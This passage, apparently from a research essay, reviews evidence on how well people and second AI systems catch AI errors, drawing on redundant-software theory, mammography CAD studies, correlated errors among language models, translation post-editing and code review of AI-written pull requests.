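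Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. To make critical programs more reliable, they proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if the teams work independently. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions programmers might write that fail on input x. The chance that two randomly chosen versions both fail is then

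E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions developed by different methods, which may have trouble with different inputs. The same reasoning applies to an AI and a person. Let a(x) be the chance that the AI gets case x wrong, and h(x) the chance that the reviewer would miss an error there. Then

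P(an error escapes) = E[a] × E[h] + Cov(a, h).

The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be difficult for both the AI and the reviewer. In the example it is about 0.45%, and adding this to the product of 0.105% gives the true figure of 0.55%. The covariance is zero if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. It is negative if the reviewer is especially good at the cases that are hard for the AI, such as a translator who grew up speaking a dialect that the AI handles badly. In that case, fewer errors escape than if the AI and the reviewer failed independently. Littlewood and Miller recognised this as a theoretical possibility for software.

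### How the share missed depends on where the AI improves

The next table keeps the same cases and the same reviewer but changes the AI.

| AI's error rate on easy and hard cases | AI's errors | Errors that escape | Share the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 9.1% | 1,810 | 591 | 33% |
| 0.1% and 9.1% (the original AI) | 1,000 | 551 | 55% |
| 0.01% and 9.1% | 919 | 546 | 59% |
| 0.01% and 0.91% | 100 | 55 | 55% |
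| 0.1% and 0.91% | 181 | 59 | 33% |

In the top three rows, the AI improves only on easy cases, and the share of its errors that the reviewer misses rises from 33% to 59%. The reviewer is exactly as careful as before, but anyone who measured only that share might conclude that the reviewer had become complacent. If the original AI becomes ten times as accurate on both kinds of case, the share stays at 55%, and if it improves only on hard cases, the share falls to 33%. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't by itself make the remaining errors harder to find.

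The formula assumes that, on any given case, the reviewer is equally likely to fail whatever the AI does. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, also give a more general model, in which the machine's output can influence the person. They illustrate it with invented but realistic figures for radiologists whose software marks suspicious spots on mammograms:

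| | Share of cancers | Software misses | Radiologist misses if the software marks the cancer | Radiologist misses if the software doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy cancers** | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| **Difficult cancers** | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, radiologists miss 18.9% of cancers overall. If the software missed a tenth as many easy cancers, this would fall only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers would reduce it to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, radiologists would miss 16.6%, because they dismiss some cancers that it marks. The calculation assumes that radiologists react to the software the same way after it improves, but Strigini and colleagues warn that they might become less attentive.

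### Cancers that software and radiologists miss

A British trial provided data on how often mammogram readers and computer-aided detection (CAD) software miss the same cancers. Fifty readers examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the software and once without it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the results in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*. Without the software, the readers missed cancers in 741 of 2,994 decisions (about 25%). Of these misses, 314 were on cancers that the software marked correctly and 427 were on cancers that it missed.

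The software missed about 16 of the 60 cancers, according to *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). Readers missed roughly 53% of the cancers that the software missed, but only about 14% of those it marked. The software and a given reader both missed a cancer in 14% of decisions, compared with about 7% if their failures had been independent.

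Those readers worked without the software's marks, so the marks can't have caused the overlap. But the trial's organisers had deliberately included 20 cancers that had been missed at an earlier screening, and a different mix of easy and hard cancers would have given a different result. The overlap was also far from complete, since about 42% of the readers' misses were on cancers that the software had marked.

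Modern AI can also miss cancers that people can easily see. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, ran an AI on 9,581 Swedish screening exams. It gave low risk scores to 7 of the 68 cancers that radiologists had found. A panel of three radiologists judged all but one of these cancers clearly visible, and six of the seven looked like a mass with radiating spikes. Lång and colleagues could not explain why the AI had missed them.

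Like the Norwegian screening data, however, these results leave out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The panel also knew that every case was a cancer. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Spanish study that did count cancers discovered later found the opposite pattern. Its AI gave low scores to 13 of the 15 interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found at screening, and to none of the 98 cancers that they had found. But some of those 13 may have been invisible at screening.

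AI sometimes finds cancers that radiologists miss. In *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) identified 128 cancers that a radiologist had seen no sign of on the mammogram. The AI marked 40 of them (31%) in the right place. In *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022), radiologists re-examined earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer. They judged that 34 of these mammograms had shown a visible cancer that the original readers missed, and the AI correctly located 27 of the 34. It did worse on another 33 mammograms with only subtle signs, where it located 18.

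These results show that an AI's remaining errors are not always the hardest ones for people to spot. The British trial suggests that they are harder on average, though its software is now more than twenty years old. None of these studies compares a weaker and a stronger version of the same system, so it is still unclear whether the remaining errors become harder to spot as an AI improves.

### When one AI checks another

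Using a second AI as the checker doesn't help much if the two systems make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

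Suppose a checker answers each question itself and objects whenever its answer differs from the first AI's. It misses an error only if it makes the same mistake. If it gets half of the questions the first AI missed wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match the first AI's, it misses 30% of the errors. If only 33% matched, it would miss about 17%. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

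AI models seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement can be misleading. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure that corrects for chance agreement and accounts for which wrong answers the models choose. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

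Mistakes in the answer key could make models seem to share more errors than they do, though. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. Such questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models approach a perfect score. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem in a study of rough numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Different models' errors still had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme values, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

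Having more models vote may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The comparison is loose, because the human figures come from earlier research and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of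 only 0.12, while those of a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. With only 62 tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.36, still far below 0.90. Two very good models don't necessarily make the same mistakes, so an organisation has to measure the overlap for the pair it intends to use.

*Three Ceilings* (2026) develops the theory for the case in which progress removes an AI's individual errors faster than the errors all AIs share. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, and a quarter of its errors are ones every other AI would also make. If a better version is wrong 1% of the time but still makes all the shared errors, those make up half of its errors. Checking with another AI can't reduce the error rate below 0.5% in either case. The paper treats this uneven progress as an assumption to test, and cites the studies by Kim, Goel and their colleagues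 as support.

Making systems work in different ways can reduce the overlap, as Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts, but the gain may be small. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had AI models write formal descriptions of what a program should do. When two descriptions were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if the models wrote both in one language, and 21.9% if they used two. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The wording of the request can matter too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) analysed the errors of AI judges and found that the most important shared factor was item difficulty. Another was whether the judges had to compare two answers or rate one on a scale.

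A person who is less accurate than a second AI may still be the better checker. If the second AI is right 99% of the time but shares half of the first AI's errors, it can catch at most half of them. A person who would do the task much less accurately but catches 60% of the first AI's errors is more useful, as long as they don't raise too many false alarms.

### When people know that someone else is checking

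Two checkers can also fail together because each relies on the other. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call "social loafing". They may also make less effort when the other checker is a machine.

In the British trial, the software seems to have influenced the readers even though they were told to look at the mammograms before looking at its marks. Alberdi and colleagues examined the cancers that a reader judged correctly either with the software or without it, but not both. When the software had marked the cancer, the reader's decision was better with the software 147 times and worse 113 times. When it had missed the cancer, the decision was better 73 times and worse 89 times. The benefits and harm largely cancelled out, which helps explain why the software made no significant difference overall. It tended to make easy cancers easier for people to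 detect and hard cancers harder, which increased the overlap between human and machine failures.

The trial contained few cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues ran a follow-up with 30 cancers, of which the software had missed 20. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output, and 19 other readers with similar experience saw them without it. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Of the other cancers, readers with the software detected 61% and readers without it detected 73%. The difference was largest for cancers on which the software had put no marks at all.

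The readers with the software may have searched less thoroughly, or they may have treated the lack of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. Their false-alarm rate was 10%, compared with 14% for the other group, although that difference was not statistically significant. From these averages, the signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 1.6 with the software and 1.7 without it, and a criterion of 0.5 with it and 0.2 without it. A greater reluctance to report cancers fits these values better than a less thorough search does. That reluctance could have been reasonable at first, because all of these readers had taken part in the original trial, where the software missed only about 30% of cancers, and the researchers had tried to conceal how much worse it was in the follow-up. But the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so part of the gap may reflect differences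 between the readers.

In the earlier example of a check that catches 80% of errors, a lone reviewer of an AI with a 1% error rate prevents one error in every 125 outputs. If a colleague also catches 80% of the errors independently, the reviewer's check prevents only one additional error in every 625 outputs. For a reviewer who weighs effort against results, a reliable colleague therefore reduces the incentive to check, just as a more accurate AI does.

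If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. But if each relaxes and catches only half, together they catch 75%, less than the 80% that one careful reviewer would catch alone. Adding the second reviewer means fewer errors are caught if each person's hit rate falls below about 55%.

A second reviewer helps even less when both reviewers find the same cases hard, even if neither relaxes. In the example with easy and hard cases, one reviewer lets 551 of the AI's 1,000 errors escape. Two such reviewers would let 328 escape, because each misses 60% of the errors in hard cases. Multiplying the average miss rate of 10.5% by itself would give only 11. Hiding each reviewer's verdict from the other keeps them from swaying each other, but it doesn't make the hard cases any easier, and both still know that someone else will look.

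## Professional review of machine translation

In machine translation research, unlike in the cancer studies, people have corrected the output of a weaker and a stronger system on the same text. Translators call this work post-editing. A post-editor compares the machine's draft with the original (the source text) sentence by sentence and corrects any errors in the draft. A second translator often revises the result.

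Post-editors rewrite whatever they object to, so a false alarm does harm only if the new wording is wrong. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, measured how often that happens. They had 16 language-technology experts and four people from the translation field, some of them teachers or students, edit French machine translations of English research abstracts. The table covers 24 texts that both groups edited.

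| | Technology experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine errors corrected** | 255 | 194 |
| **Machine errors changed but still wrong** | 30 | 33 |
| **Machine errors left untouched** | 68 | 131 |
| **Correct wording replaced by other correct wording** | 99 | 49 |
| **Correct wording replaced by an error** | 33 | 26 |

When they changed correct wording, the experts introduced an error a quarter of the time and the translators about a third of the time. Editing was still clearly worthwhile, since both groups removed more than seven errors for each one they added. But the machine had made about one error for every ten words of source text. If it had made a tenth as many and the editors had otherwise behaved the same way, the experts would have removed about 26 errors and added 33, and the translators would have removed 19 and added 26. In practice, editors would probably change less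 in a cleaner text.

The experts left about half as many errors untouched as the translators did. Minder and colleagues had encouraged the experts to edit translations of their own papers, so they often knew what the text was supposed to mean. Only four translators took part, so the gap is weak evidence about translators in general.

### Errors that read well

Older statistical systems translated phrase by phrase, and many of their mistakes were easy to see, such as untranslated words and broken grammar. Neural systems, which Google Translate adopted in 2016, write much more fluent sentences. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that this fluency can make post-editing more demanding and error-prone. On unfamiliar subjects, a neural system may produce a fluent sentence that loses the original meaning.

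Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted an error of this kind in the Dutch translation of a medical abstract. The English sentence begins "No significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses", and the translation began "Er werden geen significante verschillen gevonden". The researchers deleted "geen" ("no"), which changed the meaning to "significant differences were found".

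The altered sentence is grammatical, uses the right medical terms and reports a kind of finding common in abstracts. Someone who reads only the Dutch has no reason to suspect an error unless another sentence contradicts it. To find the error, a translator has to notice that the English contains a "No" that is missing from the Dutch. If the Dutch had been jumbled, the translator would have checked the English to understand it. When the output is fluent, translators have to compare every sentence with the source without such a prompt, although most sentences are fine. Zouhar and colleagues also cite two studies in which people who edited machine translations without seeing the source text produced worse results than people who could see it.

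### Student translators and two versions of Google Translate

In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) repeated a 2014 experiment with a newer version of Google Translate. In both experiments, Japanese university students post-edited the same 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. The first experiment had 43 students, and the second had 28 different students.

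| | Statistical system (2014) | Neural system (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| **Major errors in the draft** | 31 | 10 |
| **Minor errors in the draft** | 12 | 17 |
| **Major errors corrected** | 77.7% | 68% |
| **Major errors left per student** | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the major errors made by the newer, better system, but their final translations contained fewer than half as many major errors as when they used the older one. The difference in the share corrected is weak evidence. Yamada describes it in the conclusion as not significant, and the newer system's draft had only ten major errors, so one or two difficult sentences could account for it.

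One sentence contained 38% of all the errors that students left in the neural output. In the English, Gil Amelio, then the head of Apple, "turned to" the company NeXT for help after Apple had failed to deliver an operating system. In the Japanese, he moved to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. Students edited this sentence less than average, which suggests that most of them noticed nothing wrong. In another sentence, Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, which the system mistranslated as him having become a member. Students edited that sentence more than average but often failed to fix it, and some wrote that Jobs had invested money.

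These two sentences had also caused the most trouble in 2014. Two others that caused many errors in 2014 no longer did, because the neural system translated them better. The share of errors that students corrected could therefore have fallen even if they were just as careful, because the easier errors had disappeared and the harder ones remained. The same thing happens in the invented example of an AI that improves only on easy cases.

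Yamada's explanation is that the AI and its reviewers have similar weaknesses. The neural system made a similar mix of errors to the students when they translated from scratch, and mistranslations were the most common kind. A student who misunderstands "turned to" will not recognise the same mistake in the translation, even with the English on the same page.

### What professional translators catch

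Studies of professionals give mixed results on whether errors in meaning are harder to catch than errors in wording. Yamada cites an analysis of translations from English into Italian in which post-editors corrected 85% of the machine's errors but left a relatively high number of the errors in meaning.

In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing* (2019), Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra tracked the eye movements and keystrokes of European Commission translators. They first identified the kinds of error the Commission's translation system made, as Schaeffer explains in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*. They then showed the translators single sentences containing such errors. About half of the test words were wrong.

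The translators did best on the errors most likely to change the meaning. They corrected 74% of mistranslated words and wrong technical terms, 43% of wrong function words such as prepositions, and 18% of words with the wrong level of formality. They also changed 12% of the correct words that served as a comparison for the mistranslations. Using the 74% and 12% rates, the signal detection formulas give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 for mistranslations, slightly below that of the ideal reviewer in the first example.

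The translators looked longer at the errors they corrected than at correct words, even when their eyes first landed on the errors. They also spent longer on the matching words in the source text. This suggests that something in the German translation often struck them as odd and led them to check the source. For instance, one test sentence said there must be "Brüche" (fractures) during the working day, where the original had "breaks". This makes no sense even to someone who can't see the original. Translators may therefore catch fewer than 74% of mistranslations that do make sense, such as the Dutch sentence without "geen".

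Sarti and colleagues tested a wider range of errors in longer texts. They had 24 professional translators edit neural machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,800 words each, from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers added 13 critical errors to the drafts. A quarter of the translators saw plain drafts, and the rest saw drafts with suspect words highlighted. The highlights came from one of three sources: software trained to find errors, the translation system's uncertainty, or changes that earlier translators had agreed on.

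Translators without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors, while the three groups with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. The results varied greatly from error to error, as these six examples show.

| Planted error | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| **Game title translated literally** | 5 of 6 | 18 of 18 |
| **Verb replaced by its opposite** | 4 of 6 | 14 of 18 |
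| **Wrong enzyme** | 4 of 6 | 13 of 18 |
| **Dropped negation** | 3 of 6 | 7 of 18 |
| **Two numbers swapped** | 1 of 6 | 9 of 18 |
| **Wrong acronym** | 0 of 6 | 6 of 18 |

Of the 24 professionals, 14 did not correct the reversed medical finding, and highlights did not help with that error. The highlights based on the system's uncertainty marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but the translators who saw them corrected only 60% of the errors. These highlights also marked a lot of text that needed no change, and some translators said they had stopped relying on the highlights.

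Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. Editing improved the translations in every group, but highlights made little difference to overall quality scores. In a sample of the texts, translators without highlights reduced major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. With highlights, between 6 and 42 remained in Italian and between 18 and 32 in Dutch, depending on the kind of highlight.

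### Rarity, fluency or lack of time

A translator could overlook the missing "geen" because errors are so rare that she no longer expects one, because the sentence reads well, or because she has too little time to compare it with the English. To test whether rarity matters, researchers would have to put the same error into one text full of mistakes and another with almost none. For fluency, they would compare errors that look wrong with errors that read well, at the same frequency. For time pressure, they would give translators the same text with different deadlines or rates of pay.

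Translators usually charge by the word, as Zouhar and colleagues note, so pay affects how long they can spend on each word. Suppose a translator wants to earn $40 an hour. At 8 cents a word, she can spend 7.2 seconds on each word. If an agency pays 4 cents because the machine has already written a draft, she has 3.6 seconds. The professionals in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment averaged 5.7 seconds per word. A translator on the lower rate might stop comparing every sentence with the source, however many errors the machine makes. This problem is simpler than the one in the models where pay depends on accuracy.

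The evidence is best for fluency. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, each translator saw all the planted errors in the same set of texts, so neither pay nor the overall error rate can explain why some errors were corrected more often than others. Of the 24 translators, 23 corrected a literally translated game title, which looks wrong to anyone who knows the game's English name, but only 10 restored a missing negation. However, these are only two errors, and they differ in more than fluency.

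The rarity of errors can't explain most of the misses in these studies. The Commission's translators failed to correct a quarter of the mistranslations even though half of the test words were wrong. The translators in the study by Minder and colleagues left more than a third of the machine's errors untouched even though there was about one error in every ten words. Translators could still miss even more errors when errors are rare.

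The newer draft in Yamada's comparison had fewer major errors and also read more smoothly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rarer errors from that of fluency. Low pay and tight deadlines are unlikely explanations for the result, since the students did the work as a take-home exam and had a week to finish it. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between translators' speed and how much they improved the text. But fast translators may be more skilled, so this finding doesn't show how having to hurry affects a translator's work. None of these studies varied pay or deadlines.

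Zouhar and colleagues came closest to varying how often errors occur. They had 15 professionals post-edit English-to-Czech translations from 13 neural systems of different quality, and 17 other professionals then revised the edited translations and rated the remaining errors. The ratings were not significantly related to system quality. If post-editors always caught the same share of errors, better systems should have led to better final translations, so the result could mean that they caught a smaller share when the draft was better.

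Other explanations are possible. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, and some of the ratings probably reflected taste, because the revisers also found fault with a professional human translation that nobody had edited. Zouhar and colleagues measured each system's quality by how closely its output resembled a human translation, not by counting errors, and they didn't report what share of errors the post-editors caught. Post-editing did seem to help even with one of their best systems, whose output had an average severity rating of 0.83 unedited and 0.28 after editing.

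None of these studies varied how often errors occurred while keeping the errors themselves the same, so they do not show whether professional translators miss a larger share of errors when errors become rare. Testing this with near-perfect translations would be slow. If one 21-word passage in 1,000 were wrong, a translator working at 5.7 seconds per word would meet an error about once in 33 hours.

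The systems in these experiments were also built specifically for translation, unlike the large language models that can now translate and revise text. *CHORUS* (2026) describes a tool in which several AI agents based on such models help a professional translator, who keeps control of the result. It cites research in which models made their own translations more fluent by repeatedly revising them, but could become more biased towards their own output without outside feedback. Such revision could remove the awkward wording that prompts a translator to check the source, but leave a reversed meaning in place.

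## Professional review of AI-generated code and of AI agents' actions

Unlike translators, programmers can check AI output by running it to see whether it works. Most software teams also have a second person read the code, a practice known as code review. A developer proposes a set of changes to the team's shared code in a pull request. A colleague reads the changed lines, comments on them, and either approves the request or asks for revisions. After approval, the developer merges the changes into the shared code.

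Automated tests usually run before the reviewer starts reading, so fewer errors are left to find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain an error, and the tests expose 80 of these errors, which the developers fix. Then 2% of the pull requests the reviewer reads contain an error, instead of 10%. The remaining 20 are errors that the people who wrote the tests didn't think of, and a reviewer from the same team may not think of them either.

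AI tools let developers produce much more code, but their colleagues have no more time to review it. Careless work is also harder to recognise. Clear names and neat formatting used to suggest that the author had taken care, but an AI produces them whether or not the code is right, much as neural translation systems write fluent sentences that may be wrong. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask a human author why she wrote it that way, but if an AI agent wrote the code, the person who submitted it may not know.

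### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

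The company's total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests (early 2025 = 100)** | 100 | 310 |
| **Share with any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **Share with a written comment from a human reviewer** | 39% | 21% |
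| **Share with only silent human approval** | about 50% | about 50% |
| **Share with an AI review** | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold by April 2026, from 11 to about 99 on a relative scale. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65 on the same scale, so reviewers did more work but couldn't keep up.

Workload seems to explain the change better than trust in AI does. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, with and without the AI label, adjusting for size. Those with the label were no less likely to get a human review. After the target was announced, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The comparison is imperfect because the company decided which work to label and few pull requests lacked the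 label by the end. Still, it shows no sign that reviewers were more lenient with code they knew an AI had written.

The study also doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed. A reviewer may approve code without comment after reading it carefully and finding no problems, and this should become more common if the code gets better.

### Why a flat revert rate is hard to interpret

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company, though they might have become more common if reviewers had begun to let many more errors through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

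The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it depends on the reviewers' decisions and will stay high if they approve everything. The revert rate is more informative, but it counts only errors that someone notices and chooses to undo. The invented figures below show how very different situations can lead to the same revert rate in 1,000 pull requests.

| | Errors before review | Share reviewers catch | Errors that escape | Share of escaped errors reverted | Reverts |
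|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound review** | 100 | 60% | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| **Better code, weaker review** | 50 | 20% | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| **Weaker review, errors stay hidden** | 100 | 20% | 80 | 25% | 20 |

In the last row, twice as many errors escape as in the first, but the revert rate is the same. This could happen if developers who are too busy to review carefully are also too busy to investigate problems later. Some errors also take a long time to appear. A security flaw may do no visible harm until an attacker finds it, possibly years after the study ends.

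Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. He et al. estimate that the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, while the number of all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. The extra fixes may be repairs to new AI-written code or the result of developers using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base, but this check leaves out fixes by other people. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage.

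### Agent-written pull requests in public projects

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by five AI agents for public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Projects merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, and the rest were still open. The merge rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. These rates don't measure accuracy, because a project may reject a correct change that it doesn't want, but they don't suggest that reviewers were reviewing the work of near-perfect AI.

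In the data that *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) analysed, 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests merged within six minutes of being created. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes is long enough to carefully review only a small change, though the person who gave the agent its task may have read the code before the pull request opened, and a bot sometimes does the merging. The 2.2 hours may also include long periods when nobody was reviewing the code.

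Counts of reviews and comments don't reliably measure human checking, because many of the reviewers are also AI systems. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews on 71% of agent-written pull requests, slightly more than on human-written ones in the same projects. But only AI agents took part in 58% of the reviewed cases, so people left a recorded review on only about 30% of all agent-written pull requests. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

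*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from people. The study suggests that reviewers engage more actively with agents' work. But some of the extra comments may be instructions to the agents, and the overall difference is negligible by the study's own measure of effect size.

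Records of merges and approvals also can't show whether anyone read the code. Researchers studying a financial technology startup for *Who Approved This?* (2026) therefore asked its two engineers privately whether they read every changed line of agent-built pull requests, and whether they could tell when an agent had prepared a pull request opened from another person's account. The answers to such questions depend on people's memory and candour.

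A larger survey, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), supports part of what the records show. Developers said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it were no less likely to struggle to keep up with the volume and pace of review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review spread to most pull requests, but the queue for reviews with written human comments never returned to its earlier speed. Some organisations have stopped trying to keep up, such as the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents, quoted in *Level Up!*, forbid human review of code.

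### How often developers spot planted security flaws

None of these field studies can measure a hit rate, because nobody knows how many errors the code contained. Two controlled experiments avoid this problem by planting security flaws in human-written code.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The code contained one ordinary bug and one security flaw. For 80 participants, the flaw was SQL injection, in which a program inserts a user's input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker alter the command. For the other 66, the program accepted a negative number that would benefit the user.

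In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two flaws in 160 lines of code for registering users. The code copied passwords into an error log, and it used MD5, an outdated method for scrambling passwords. Some of the 150 participants received ordinary review instructions, while others read that the researchers were interested in security.

| Planted flaw | Year | Reviewers | Told to look for security problems? | Share who found it |
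|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL injection** | 2021 | 80 | No | 65% |
| **Negative number accepted** | 2021 | 66 | No | 21% |
| **Passwords in error log** | 2022 | 33 | No | 3% |
| **Outdated scrambling method** | 2022 | 33 | No | 21% |
| **Passwords in error log** | 2022 | 41 | Yes | 46% |
| **Outdated scrambling method** | 2022 | 41 | Yes | 61% |

A single instruction made a very large difference in the 2022 experiment. Two other groups received a security checklist as well as the instruction, but they did not do significantly better than people who had only the instruction.

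Every participant's code contained a flaw, so the low hit rates can't be due to flaws being rare in the experiments. But participants may have brought expectations from their jobs, where code reviews are seldom about security flaws. Braz and colleagues cite research on the Chromium web browser in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

The instruction could have worked by making reviewers expect a flaw or by telling them what kind of problem to look for. The reviewers' explanations fit the second possibility. Those who did not get the instruction and missed the logged passwords most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security.

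The 2021 experiment also shows that knowing a flaw is present may not be enough to find it. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the negative number, only 7 did. The other 45 still couldn't identify it in about 140 lines of code. Some mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, and others said they lacked the knowledge. Making reviewers expect a vulnerability is unlikely to help much with a flaw like this.

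These hit rates come from volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code. Most people who opened the experiments' web pages did not finish, and those who did may have been more motivated than average. The volunteers also had no colleague to ask and no stake in the program.

Neither experiment varied how common the flaws were, so neither can show how hit rates change as AI improves. The planted flaws were much denser than flaws would be in near-perfect AI's work. The experiments had one flaw for every 80 to 145 lines. If 1% of pull requests contained a security flaw and each pull request was 61 lines long, the median at the company He and colleagues studied, there would be one flaw in about 6,100 lines.

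AI-written code has not always been that clean. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) examined 7,703 public files that developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and found recognisable vulnerabilities in about 12% of them.

### Checking code that an AI wrote

Studies with AI-written code are smaller and measure something slightly different, because the participants usually direct the AI themselves. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that the task description had not mentioned. One noticed at once that the AI's code accepted any user ID sent with a request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI about further security concerns, and it listed some that the participant had not considered. The remaining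 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

These sessions had no comparison group, so they can't show that the AI made people less careful. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared people who used Copilot with people who didn't, on two programming tasks. Nobody in either group wrote a fully secure solution, although participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Most were still confident that their code was secure. Fewer people in the Copilot group said their code was insecure (one versus three on the first task, two versus five on the second), but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers' confidence in their own checking is therefore poor evidence of what they have caught, whether or not they use AI.

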